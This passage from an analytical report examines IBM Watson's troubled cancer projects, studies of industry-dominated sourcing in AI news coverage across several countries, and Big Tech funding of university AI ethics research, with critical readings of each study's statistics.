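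Other obstacles were technical. In her first interview on the subject, which STAT published in September 2017, Chin said that teaching a machine to read a patient record was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Her team spent many hours on doctors' abbreviations, errors and differing styles. The 2013 release had presented the ability to read these records as already shown. Chin also called the shortage of data a showstopper. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal which small groups respond to a drug, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more data.

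MIT Technology Review concluded that the trouble in Houston stemmed mainly from disputes over management and funding, and that most criticism of Watson did not concern a specific flaw in the technology. The audit is weak support for that view. The auditors found fault with contracts and purchasing because that was what they examined. They stated that they offered no opinion on the science or on how well the system worked, which they left to an outside consultant. Chin blames the technology more, though she had an obvious interest in not blaming her own management.

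### What the hospital gained and lost

MD Anderson paid for its Watson project itself, though technology companies often pay for such projects, according to Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017). People who worry about company money in universities usually have the reverse in mind, a company that pays a university and gains influence over it. IBM received about $39 million and the use of one of the most respected names in cancer care. STAT later called the alliance "essentially the early face of Watson in health care".

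The hospital gained attention for its Moon Shots Program, which relied on gifts. The programme had raised $139 million in its first year and was expected to cost $3 billion over ten years. However, most of the first year's money came in before the Watson announcement, and no figures show how much the association with IBM brought in afterwards. The hospital also got a prototype and some experience of how hard the problem was.

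MD Anderson's losses are easier to document. It had no system it could use on patients, and it looked for other contractors to replace IBM. Ronald DePinho, the hospital's president and Chin's husband, resigned soon after the audit was published. The magazine CIO attributed his resignation to the project, but his relations with the faculty had been strained since at least 2013. The project also hurt the donors, who had given their money for cancer research.

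### The STAT investigations

IBM's main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, came from a separate partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. STAT interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts for a September 2017 investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. More than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology. Watson's health products cost $200 to $1,000 per patient.

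A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which treatment Watson for Oncology should recommend for each kind of patient, and the system searched the literature only for supporting articles. It did not learn from whether patients lived or died. STAT's reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer where the doctors had to choose recommendations for situations in which, one of them said, there was no good evidence. Buyers could easily misunderstand what the product did. An IBM sales representative had said that it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, and the head of a New Jersey hospital group told STAT that it drew on how doctors treat cancer around the world.

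Almost all the published research on the product measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson and a hospital's own doctors agreed. Doctors at a Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and dropped the project, while rates reported in some other countries were as high as 96%. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients and counted the doctors' choice as a match even if Watson had only listed it "for consideration". New York doctors had written Watson's advice, so a high score showed mainly that local doctors agreed with them. It could not show that patients did better. All but one of the studies STAT found came from a paying customer, had IBM employees as co-authors, or both.

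IBM acknowledged that the product was in its infancy but said it was improving quickly and saving doctors time. It pointed out that Chin's project was separate and that Memorial Sloan Kettering's specialists had validated Watson for Oncology. Andrew Norden, who was deputy health chief of IBM Watson until that August, disagreed that the company should have run a clinical trial before selling the product, saying that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. The analogy is poor because a parachute's benefit is obvious, while the benefit of one chemotherapy over another often shows up only in a trial.

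Some users had good reason to be pleased with Watson. A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time, so its patients got advice based on expertise they could not otherwise have reached. The person who reported this worked for the hospital's majority owner. The benefit is still plausible, but it is much smaller than a revolution in cancer care.

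In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (quoted in Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). The documents came from two presentations that Norden himself had given in June and July 2017, according to Brown, in *IBM Watson Reportedly Recommended Cancer Treatments That Were 'Unsafe and Incorrect'*. STAT published the article with his remark about parachutes in September 2017.

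A columnist in The Japan Times (2018) noted that doctors used Watson alongside their own judgement and that there were no reports of harm to patients. Internal testing is also meant to find errors. The documents are more damaging as evidence of what IBM's managers knew while the company was still promoting the product. IBM replied that it had kept improving Watson in response to client feedback and new research, with 11 software releases in the previous year.

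### The sale of Watson Health

Andrea Downing Peck, writing on a news site for medical laboratories, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that IBM was losing clients for Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners for an undisclosed price. Much of that business, including databases and imaging software, came from companies IBM had bought rather than from the *Jeopardy!* machine. One of those companies, Truven Health Analytics, had cost IBM $2.6 billion. The new owner renamed the business Merative.

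Researchers kept studying Watson for Oncology after hospitals had lost interest in it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a recent review, found 26 studies of the product, in which its agreement with teams of doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Medical AI now relies largely on neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and images. These networks can read free-text notes, which defeated Chin's team, far better than Watson could.

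## Who speaks about AI in the news: Britain, Canada and later counts

The Texas Tribune quoted two people about MD Anderson's Watson system, and both worked for partners in the project. To find out whether such sourcing is typical, researchers have counted the sources in hundreds or thousands of articles about AI. In Britain, Indonesia and the United States, people from companies were the largest group of sources. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the coverage uncritical.

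### The British count of 2018

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* reports that the sample held 760 articles and that the outlets had different political leanings. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's product, initiative or announcement. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation.

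Brennen and Nielsen also recorded where each source worked. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources, mostly chief executives or other senior managers, and universities supplied 17%. Industry had about six times as many sources as government. Each person was counted once, so the total does not reflect repeated quotes from people like the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who featured in 12% of the articles.

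Companies supplied a third of the sources, the largest share of any group but not a majority. Universities and government together supplied a little over a fifth, so more than two-fifths came from outside all three groups. The 60% figure is better evidence of company influence because it concerns what reporters chose to write about. It does not show that a press release prompted each article, or that the article was friendly.

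The criticism of the coverage is based on what the articles said as well as on the counts. Reporters presented AI as a solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery and rarely asked whether it was the best one. Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets focused more on discrimination and privacy. J. Scott Brennen, who led the study, argued that the coverage treats AI as a private commercial matter and so leaves little room for public action.

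The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, misreports one of the institute's findings. It states that a third of articles came from industry, but the finding was that a third of sources did. If ten articles each quote one executive, one professor and one minister, industry supplies a third of the sources but appears in every article. The error may therefore understate how often companies appear. Silicon Republic reported the figure correctly.

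### Professors with company jobs

Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, checked how independent the best-known academics were of industry. They searched Google Scholar, a database of academic publications, for people with a university email address who described themselves as specialists in AI or a related field. They took the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, and counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets mentioned each one in connection with AI between September 1980 and September 2019. They dropped Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954, and one British scholar whose data were unreliable.

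Brennen and colleagues counted a scholar as affiliated with industry only if a for-profit company clearly employed that person. They did not count involvement in small start-ups.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars with an industry affiliation | 20 of 149 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Share of mentions for the ten most mentioned scholars | 76.9% | 70.0% |
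| Scholars with no mentions at all | 61.7% | 56.0% |

Women made up 18 of the 300 scholars and received 6.7% of the mentions. Having more academic citations did not predict more news coverage, but working for a company did. Using a statistical model that allows for citations, years of research, gender and field, Brennen and colleagues estimated that industry-affiliated scholars received 34.6 times as many mentions as the others in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States.

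Those multipliers are very imprecise. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 11 to 108 for Britain and 9 to 48 for the United States. The table allows a simpler comparison. In Britain, the 20 industry-affiliated scholars averaged 2.8% of all mentions each (56.6 ÷ 20), while the other 129 averaged 0.34% each (43.4 ÷ 129), a ratio of about eight. The same calculation for the United States gives about 11. Even these averages depend on a few famous people, since twelve scholars across both countries received 64% of the mentions. Nine of the twelve had strong industry ties.

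It is also unclear whether industry jobs bring scholars more coverage, because companies may hire scholars who are already well known, as Brennen and colleagues acknowledge. They recorded where people worked in 2019 but counted mentions from 1980 onwards, so a professor whom Google hired in 2015 would add decades of earlier coverage to the industry total. They counted mentions rather than quotations. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is in the sample because his Google Scholar profile listed a university address, and many stories that name him are about DeepMind. But the study ignored start-ups, which hides some professors' financial interests.

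Interviews with 17 British technology journalists help explain why so few people get so much attention. One estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Another said broadcasters who find a plausible, fluent speaker tend to stick with that person for too long. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material gathered by other journalists, including their quotations, so a researcher who appears in one story is likely to appear in several more.

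### Canada, 2012–2021

Much of the money behind AI in Canada was public. The federal government launched a national AI strategy in 2017, and public commitments passed C$1 billion within a few years. Two of the field's most eminent researchers worked in Canada, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

In *Entraîner l'actualité* ("Training the News", 2023), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues studied how the press covered this boom. They collected 7,244 articles on AI published between 2012 and 2021 in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*. One program picked out the names of people and organisations, and another grouped articles by words that tend to occur together (topic modelling). The researchers interpreted these groups and also interviewed 14 journalists.

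Business, the economy and the funding of AI formed the largest set of topics, with 2,526 articles, followed by possible uses of the technology, with 2,010. Nearly 45% of the French-language articles appeared in the business pages (the English-language data did not record the page). One journalist's impression was that newspapers present new technologies in a very "wow" way 90% of the time.

*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), by members of the same team, names four people who appeared disproportionately often in the coverage: Bengio, Hinton, Joëlle Pineau and Jean-François Gagné. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, or about one article in 20 if the count covers the whole collection. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more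 often.

These people had several roles at once. Bengio founded Mila, a Montreal research institute that relies on public funds, and co-founded the start-up Element AI with Gagné. Pineau was a professor at McGill University and also worked for Meta. Many Canadian AI researchers also held decision-making posts at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which passes public money to university AI chairs. Readers who saw only the title "AI expert" would not know that the expert might also run a company or advise the body that distributed the grants. One journalist justified relying on such people by asking who could better explain AI than "the one who is actually making it".

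The government also supplied ready-made material. In 2018 it committed nearly C$1 billion to five "superclusters", groups of companies and universities that were to develop new technology together. One of them was Scale AI, a Montreal consortium unrelated to the American data company of the same name. Several newspapers printed the same quotation from the innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, who compared the plan to Silicon Valley.

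Some journalists were sceptical. The columnist Konrad Yakabuski argued in 2020 that a billion dollars could not transform a two-trillion-dollar economy. Late that year the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who reviews federal spending, could not tell whether the superclusters would speed up innovation, because the government had set no measures for it. The business news site The Logic later found Scale AI by far the slowest of the five superclusters.

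Public money can generate favourable news about government AI policy, as a later case in Quebec shows. In 2020 the provincial government set up Forum IA Québec to promote the use of AI. The forum commissioned a ranking from Tortoise Media, a British news organisation, which placed Quebec among the world's leaders and gave the government's AI strategy a high mark. *La Presse* reported the result in 2022. Mahdi Khelfaoui, a professor at the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, pointed out in an opinion article that the mark depended partly on how much governments had spent. A government could therefore raise its mark by spending more, even if the spending achieved nothing.

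### The argument that the press "froze out" controversy

In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) use the title phrase to describe how a disputed technology comes to look uncontroversial. Through their ordinary dealings with one another, journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and governments cool down arguments that continue among researchers and policymakers. This does not require a conspiracy or an order from an editor.

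Most of the evidence concerns what the newspapers left out. No researcher who studies AI critically appeared more than 40 times. The most cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. Topic modelling found many articles on AI ethics but little on the interests that professors, companies and ministries share. None of the 14 journalists raised those shared interests as a democratic problem. Scale AI, which managed more than C$280 million of federal investment in 2020–21, came up only sporadically in the interviews. One reporter explained that stories tend to be about the company that receives the money, and seldom about "ceux qui tiennent les cordons de la bourse" (the people who hold the purse strings).

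The newspapers did cover some controversies, including those over Sidewalk Labs (a sister company of Google that planned a high-tech district in Toronto), the facial recognition company Clearview AI and the sale of Element AI. But Dandurand and colleagues say these disputes soon faded. They also think the language of "ethical AI" suited organisations that preferred voluntary principles to binding law.

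The counts are good evidence that critics and funding received little attention, but weaker evidence of a cooling process. Topic modelling detects only subjects that fill many articles, so a few tough investigations of Scale AI could have appeared without forming a topic. The team also didn't compare AI with another subsidised industry, such as aircraft manufacturing, and reporters may neglect public subsidies in general. The journalists explained their choices by shrinking budgets, limited space and readers' interest in how technology would affect their own lives. Those pressures fit the argument about freezing out, but they would also limit coverage of subjects that nobody wanted to cool down. The interviews took place in the summer of 2021 (Blottière, 2023), so the journalists were recalling up to nine years of work.

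In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development, and warned that AI could destabilise democracy. Dandurand and colleagues see this as another way researchers shape expectations. They argue that the letter overshadowed present harms such as worker exploitation and racism, and promoted "responsible AI" as the remedy. But if both praise and warnings are treated as promotion, nothing Bengio said could be evidence against their argument. The team also had an interest in who gets quoted. Its members are largely social scientists who complain that social scientists are absent from the news, and they planned a database of such experts for reporters. This does not make their counts wrong, but it is a reason for caution, as it would be if computer scientists complained that the news quoted too few of them.

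Facebook also paid some news organisations directly, on undisclosed terms, to feature links to their articles, after it and Google had taken most of the advertising money that had supported Canadian newspapers. The journalists said that editors rarely dictated a story or its angle, and the study offers no evidence that the payments changed coverage of AI.

### Counts since ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It covers 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, eight based in the United States, five in Britain and five in India, and excludes sites that require a subscription, including the *New York Times*. The 5,846 articles in the sample averaged 132 a month before the release and 842 a month after it. The abstract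 describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly average rose about sixfold.

The researchers used software that labels each sentence by the kind of situation it describes, such as a warning, a statement or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. They then coded 400 danger-related sentences by hand, half from each period. The share in which AI itself was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Part of the increase came from AI-assisted fraud and abuse, and part from vague references to "AI risks". References to leaders and statements also became more common, which suggests that reporters were drawing more on executives, politicians and experts.

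Some of the change could come from the way the team gathered the articles. Google search may favour recent pages, and the mix of outlets shifted. For example, only about 1% of the collected Fox News articles came from the first six months. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events, such as the open letter that Bengio signed.

Rio Tuasikal, a researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London, modelled an Indonesian count on the British one in *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (2024). The study covered 777 articles that five free news sites published from January to June 2024. Of their 1,025 sources, 55.6% represented business, 16.4% government and 13% universities. The AI industry was the subject of 58.9% of the articles, close to the British figure of six years earlier, while 23.5% discussed effects on society and work, and 16.2% misuse and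 regulation.

The articles averaged only 1.3 sources each, so many must have had no second opinion. Tuasikal concludes that the sites let promotional messages pass as journalism. To show that directly, a researcher would have to compare the articles with company press releases, as the Cardiff group did for health news.

The highest figure is for the *New York Times*. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of its articles from January to March 2024. In the sample, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, as did 61% of all the people mentioned. Only 3.5% of those mentioned belonged to civil society organisations. Barakat also found that reporters called people from companies "AI experts" but described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". This wording could suggest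 to readers that real expertise lies in companies.

The article does not give the number of stories in the sample, so readers cannot judge how much chance might have affected the percentages. The sample was also broad. It included a story about a court dismissing a lawsuit that Musk's company X had brought against a group that monitors hate speech. A reporter covering that case would need to mention X's owner, whatever the newspaper's attitude to AI.

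### Evidence of caution and conflict

Nielsen (2024), writing for the Reuters Institute, which he then directed, concluded from research like this that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about AI at face value. He also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive about AI and focused on its economic side. But technologists told Nielsen that coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt likewise sees an "AI panic" in some reporting, which favours claims about human extinction over present problems.

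Two recent studies partly support the view that reporters are less credulous than the British and Canadian work suggests. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found fascination with ChatGPT but also much attention to tension and uncertainty, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Reporters described power struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

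Magalhães and Smit named the common theme "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will change society whatever anyone does, but nobody knows how. A Canadian journalist had similarly described to Dandurand and colleagues a general acceptance that AI research and deployment would go on. Magalhães argues that this theme served Big Tech and that newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The newspapers' text cannot show whose interests the theme serves. A reporter who believes that AI is coming regardless might use the same language to demand strict regulation. The belief may also have been a reasonable forecast.

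Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles from three American newspapers. They classified 46% of the articles as stressing benefits, 37% as stressing costs and the rest as neither. The positive balance comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half of the sample and stressed benefits in 58% of its articles. In the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* combined, about 34% of articles stressed benefits and 46% stressed costs.

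Just over half of the articles mentioned shortcomings of AI. Claims that expectations had not been met were more common than extravagant promises. These promises often filled only a sentence or two and came from people developing the product. Predictions of doom were also rare, and only five articles mentioned mass job losses.

Vicsek and colleagues counted a source as having a stake in an AI product if the source was involved in developing or selling it. This is a better test than whether the source worked for a company, because it includes university researchers describing their own systems. Of the 52 articles that quoted only sources with a stake, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 46% of the 115 that also quoted others and 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. Politicians, former company employees and activists mostly appeared in critical articles, although activists appeared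 in only eight of the 208.

These gaps are large, but they do not show that adding a critic would have changed a story. Articles without any interested source may include opinion columns and reports on regulation, which would be more critical anyway. Journalists also added their own objections, so 21% of the articles that quoted only interested parties still stressed costs. That share was 38% at the *New York Times* and 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

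### Why the results differ

Three of these studies cover the *New York Times*. Barakat found that technology companies dominated its quotations in early 2024. Magalhães and Smit described its reporting as full of tension and conflict, and Vicsek and colleagues found that slightly more of its articles stressed costs (43%) than benefits (38%). The results are compatible because Barakat counted the people quoted, while the other two studies examined what the articles conveyed.

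Even the percentages for business sources do not all measure the same thing. Tuasikal refers to an earlier American count in which newspapers cited business sources 64.7% of the time, scientists 29.1% and other experts 23.6%. These add up to 117.4%, so they cannot be shares of a single total, and each is presumably the percentage of articles that quoted at least one person of that kind.

| Study | Articles | What the percentage measures | Business or industry |
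|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen, Britain, 2018 | 760 | Unique sources | 33% |
| Earlier American count, cited by Tuasikal | Not given | Probably articles with at least one business source | 64.7% |
| Vicsek and colleagues, United States, 2021–22 | 208 | Articles with at least one source linked to a business | 75% |
| Tuasikal, Indonesia, 2024 | 777 | Sources | 55.6% |
| Barakat, *New York Times*, 2024 | Not given | People quoted | 67% (technology industry only) |

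The British and Indonesian figures are the most comparable, and they differ by more than 20 percentage points. The gap could reflect differences in the two countries' journalism, the kinds of outlet studied or the years between the studies, so the table does not show that company influence grew from 2018 to 2024. Measuring a trend would require repeated counts of the same outlets with the same coding rules.

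Timing also affects tone. The number of AI articles in the three American newspapers peaked in 2019, fell, and then shot up in 2023, so Vicsek and colleagues studied a quiet year and Barakat a busy one. The subjects covered also changed. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), a study of English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024, identifies six main narratives, including technology as business, surveillance, the politics of data, and the contest between AI and humans. A study that sampled mostly product news would give companies a larger role than one that sampled stories about surveillance.

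The choice of outlets matters for a similar reason. Business sections focus on business questions, and the five Indonesian sites were free to read, while the three American papers in the study by Vicsek and colleagues are elite titles. Studies also differ in which articles they count as being about AI. The British sample included articles that merely referred to AI, but Vicsek and colleagues required it to be central to the headline or first paragraph.

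### Accuracy and readers' beliefs

Counting who is quoted does not show whether an article is accurate, because an executive can describe a product correctly and an independent professor can misjudge it. None of these researchers systematically compared the sources' claims with the evidence. Brennen acknowledged in *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, a trade-press report on the 2018 study, that the coverage's suggestion of a massive influence on many areas of life "may very well be the case".

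A cautious tone does not prove that an article is accurate either. Vicsek and colleagues classified a 2022 article's statement that people were living in "the golden era of AI" as hype because of its wording. ChatGPT came out that same year. Writers of other articles in the sample described AI's progress as a series of small steps and told readers to lower their expectations. AI has since advanced far faster than they implied. Classifying articles by tone cannot show which writers had good evidence at the time.

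Counts of sources also do not measure what readers believe. They give the same weight to an article that hardly anyone opened and one that millions read. Ryazanov and colleagues chose free sites because the wider public tends to get its news there, whereas much of the earlier research relied on the *New York Times*. Vicsek and colleagues add that readers rarely adopt a newspaper's framing in full, since education, personal values and experience of the subject affect how they respond.

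Americans' opinion of AI does not depend only on how prominent the industry is in the news. The national panel rated AI scientists below other scientists between 2023 and 2025, when most of the people quoted in Barakat's sample came from companies. Readers may have discounted what the companies told them, or reacted to the warnings that were also common in the news after ChatGPT's release. Public opinion might have been even more negative if reporters had quoted fewer people from the industry.

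## Technology company money in university AI research

People trust a professor's opinion of an AI product partly because the professor does not work for the company that sells it. But technology companies support university research through grants, awards, student fellowships and part-time jobs, and academics disagree about whether this money affects what they study and conclude. An early dispute concerned AI ethics, the study of how AI systems can harm people and how companies ought to build and use them.

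### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) counted the tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto who had taken money from Big Tech, using what they had posted online about their careers and funding. The paper defined Big Tech as 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, OpenAI and Element AI, the Montreal start-up that Bengio co-founded.

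The study first counted direct funding, meaning any grant or award from one of these companies at any point in a professor's career. It then counted any financial tie, which also covered company money for graduate study and past work for the companies, including internships and consulting. The percentages leave out professors who had posted too little information to classify.

| Group | Professors | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
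|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics, 2015–2020 | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 58% figure for AI ethics is based on 33 professors. Another 16 in that group had posted too little information to be classified, so the true share could be from 39%, if none of the 16 had company funding, to 71%, if all of them did.

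Professors who worked on AI of any kind had the same rate. Abdalla and Abdalla reported this group separately because Big Tech's growing interest in AI as a whole "may be a large confounding factor", meaning that it could also explain the pattern. The equal rates suggest that companies fund these professors because they work on AI, whether or not they write about ethics. The wider test shows a gap, 97% against 88%, but it amounts to about three people, since 29 of the 33 would have had a tie at the lower rate instead of 32.

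Abdalla and Abdalla also wrote that most AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". Their data cannot show this, because they count a professor who won one small award 15 years earlier the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google. Their evidence about ethics workshops is stronger. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. The exception was a workshop on financial services, which featured four heads of AI from big banks.

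The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert effort on behalf of the tobacco company Philip Morris to find European scientists who would testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Much of the paper compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, tobacco companies bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with health researchers. They set up a council that gave hundreds of millions of dollars to university scientists. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. The companies later showed juries the list of universities they had supported.

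Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar pattern in the late 2010s, when technology companies responded to public criticism by funding research on "responsible" AI. They know the tobacco companies' motives from internal documents that came out in lawsuits, but they have no comparable documents for technology companies, so they do not claim that Big Tech deliberately set out to influence universities. They also concede that most people think the technology industry has done more good than harm. They kept the comparison partly for its shock value, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. The tobacco case is good evidence that a funder can bias a whole field without falsifying any results, but it is not evidence that this has happened in AI.

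Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google itself accepts that funding can be a reason to distrust research. In 2017 the company dismissed a critical report by the Campaign for Accountability, citing the group's funding from Oracle, a rival. The paper's list of Big Tech companies omits Oracle, however, so a professor with Oracle money could have counted as having none from Big Tech. Mohamed Abdalla co-wrote the paper despite having interned at Google, which would count as a financial tie under the paper's wider test.

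### Facebook's institute in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook agreed to pay for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, confirmed the €6.5 million gift at a conference in the city, according to TUM (2019).

Facebook's announcement, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019), put its funding for the institute at $7.5 million over five years and used the word "independent" five times, including once in the headline. Facebook also looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which it said would make them more "actionable and impactful". A funder that comments on proposals can influence them without a veto, because researchers can guess which ones it would like.

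The institute's director, the business ethics professor Christoph Lütge, defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said written terms left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research and no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. The money would pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts. He argued that with no permanent professors to support, the institute would be under less pressure to please Facebook in the hope of a second grant. But an institute with mostly temporary staff must find new money or shrink when the grant ends, and Facebook had called its contribution "initial". Lütge said he was looking for other backers.

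In the same article, Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology warned universities about "ethics washing", in which a company claims to act ethically to try to avoid regulation. She said she knew too little about the Munich institute to judge it. Lütge acknowledged that some companies fund academics for this purpose, but he saw nothing wrong with Facebook improving its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. The German site Netzpolitik called the gift a successful marketing measure in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* ("Why Facebook is funding an institute for ethics in Munich"). Any benefit to Facebook's reputation began with the announcement, before the institute had produced any research.

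In July Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian state parliament, asked the state government for the wording of the contract. The science ministry's reply appears in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), a record of members' questions. The ministry did not have the text, but it ruled out any influence by Facebook because the university had reported that the money came without conditions.

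The contract did contain at least one condition. According to Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University who wrote about the contract in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, the university needed Facebook's written approval before it could replace Lütge as director. Such a clause gives Facebook no say over individual studies, and donors may reasonably want to know who will run what they pay for. But it does give the company influence, and a director who knows that the funder can block a successor is in an unusual position. The clause also shows that official assurances are weak evidence when they come from people who have not read the contract. The contract alone cannot show whether the clause or the money affected the institute's research.

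### How often researchers cite company-funded papers

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, as recorded in the publications database Scopus. One person checked each funder named more than ten times and classified it as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Software then searched the rarer names for matches with the companies on that list. "Big Tech" in the paper's title therefore covers companies of any size.

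This method misses a lot because authors forget to name funders and companies often give computing power or data instead of cash. A paper that company employees wrote as part of their job may thank no funder, so it would count as unfunded. The database also lacked NeurIPS, so the team replaced it with another conference.

Company-funded papers rose from 4% of the total in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. The fall covers only two years and came before most of the AI boom and OpenAI's recent programmes for academics. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving away from conferences. For example, Meta released its paper on the Llama language model as a preprint, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. If companies were moving away, their influence on the field could have grown while their share of conference papers shrank.

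To compare citations fairly between groups of different sizes, the team devised the Citation Preference Ratio. It divides the citations a group of papers receives by the number it would receive if citations were spread in proportion to the number of papers:

CPR = C(f) ÷ (C × N(f)/N)

Here C(f) is the number of citations to papers with funding type f, C is the number of citations to all papers, N(f) is the number of papers with that funding type, and N is the number of all papers. Suppose 1,000 papers receive 20,000 citations in total, and 100 of those papers are company-funded. The company-funded papers are a tenth of the total, so their expected number of citations is 2,000. If they receive 2,600, their ratio is 2,600 ÷ 2,000 = 1.3. A ratio below 1 would mean that they received fewer citations than expected.

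The ratio for company-funded papers had risen above 1 by 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their much lower plain citation counts.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

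The median is the best evidence that company-funded papers receive more citations. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of publicly funded and 2% of unfunded ones, but these figures are misleading because they are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h such that h of the group's papers have at least h citations each. To score 100%, a group of 570 papers would need at least 570 citations for every paper, while the 893 publicly funded papers would need at least 893 each. The calculation therefore tends to favour small groups.

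The link between funding type and citations is also weak. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. That share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives about 1.8%.

The paper's other two findings are less striking than its title suggests. Company-funded papers cite each other more than other papers cite them, by two percentage points, but this tendency to cite their own group is even stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also cite newer work, but their references are on average only about three months newer than those of unfunded papers.

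### Undisclosed ties in social media research

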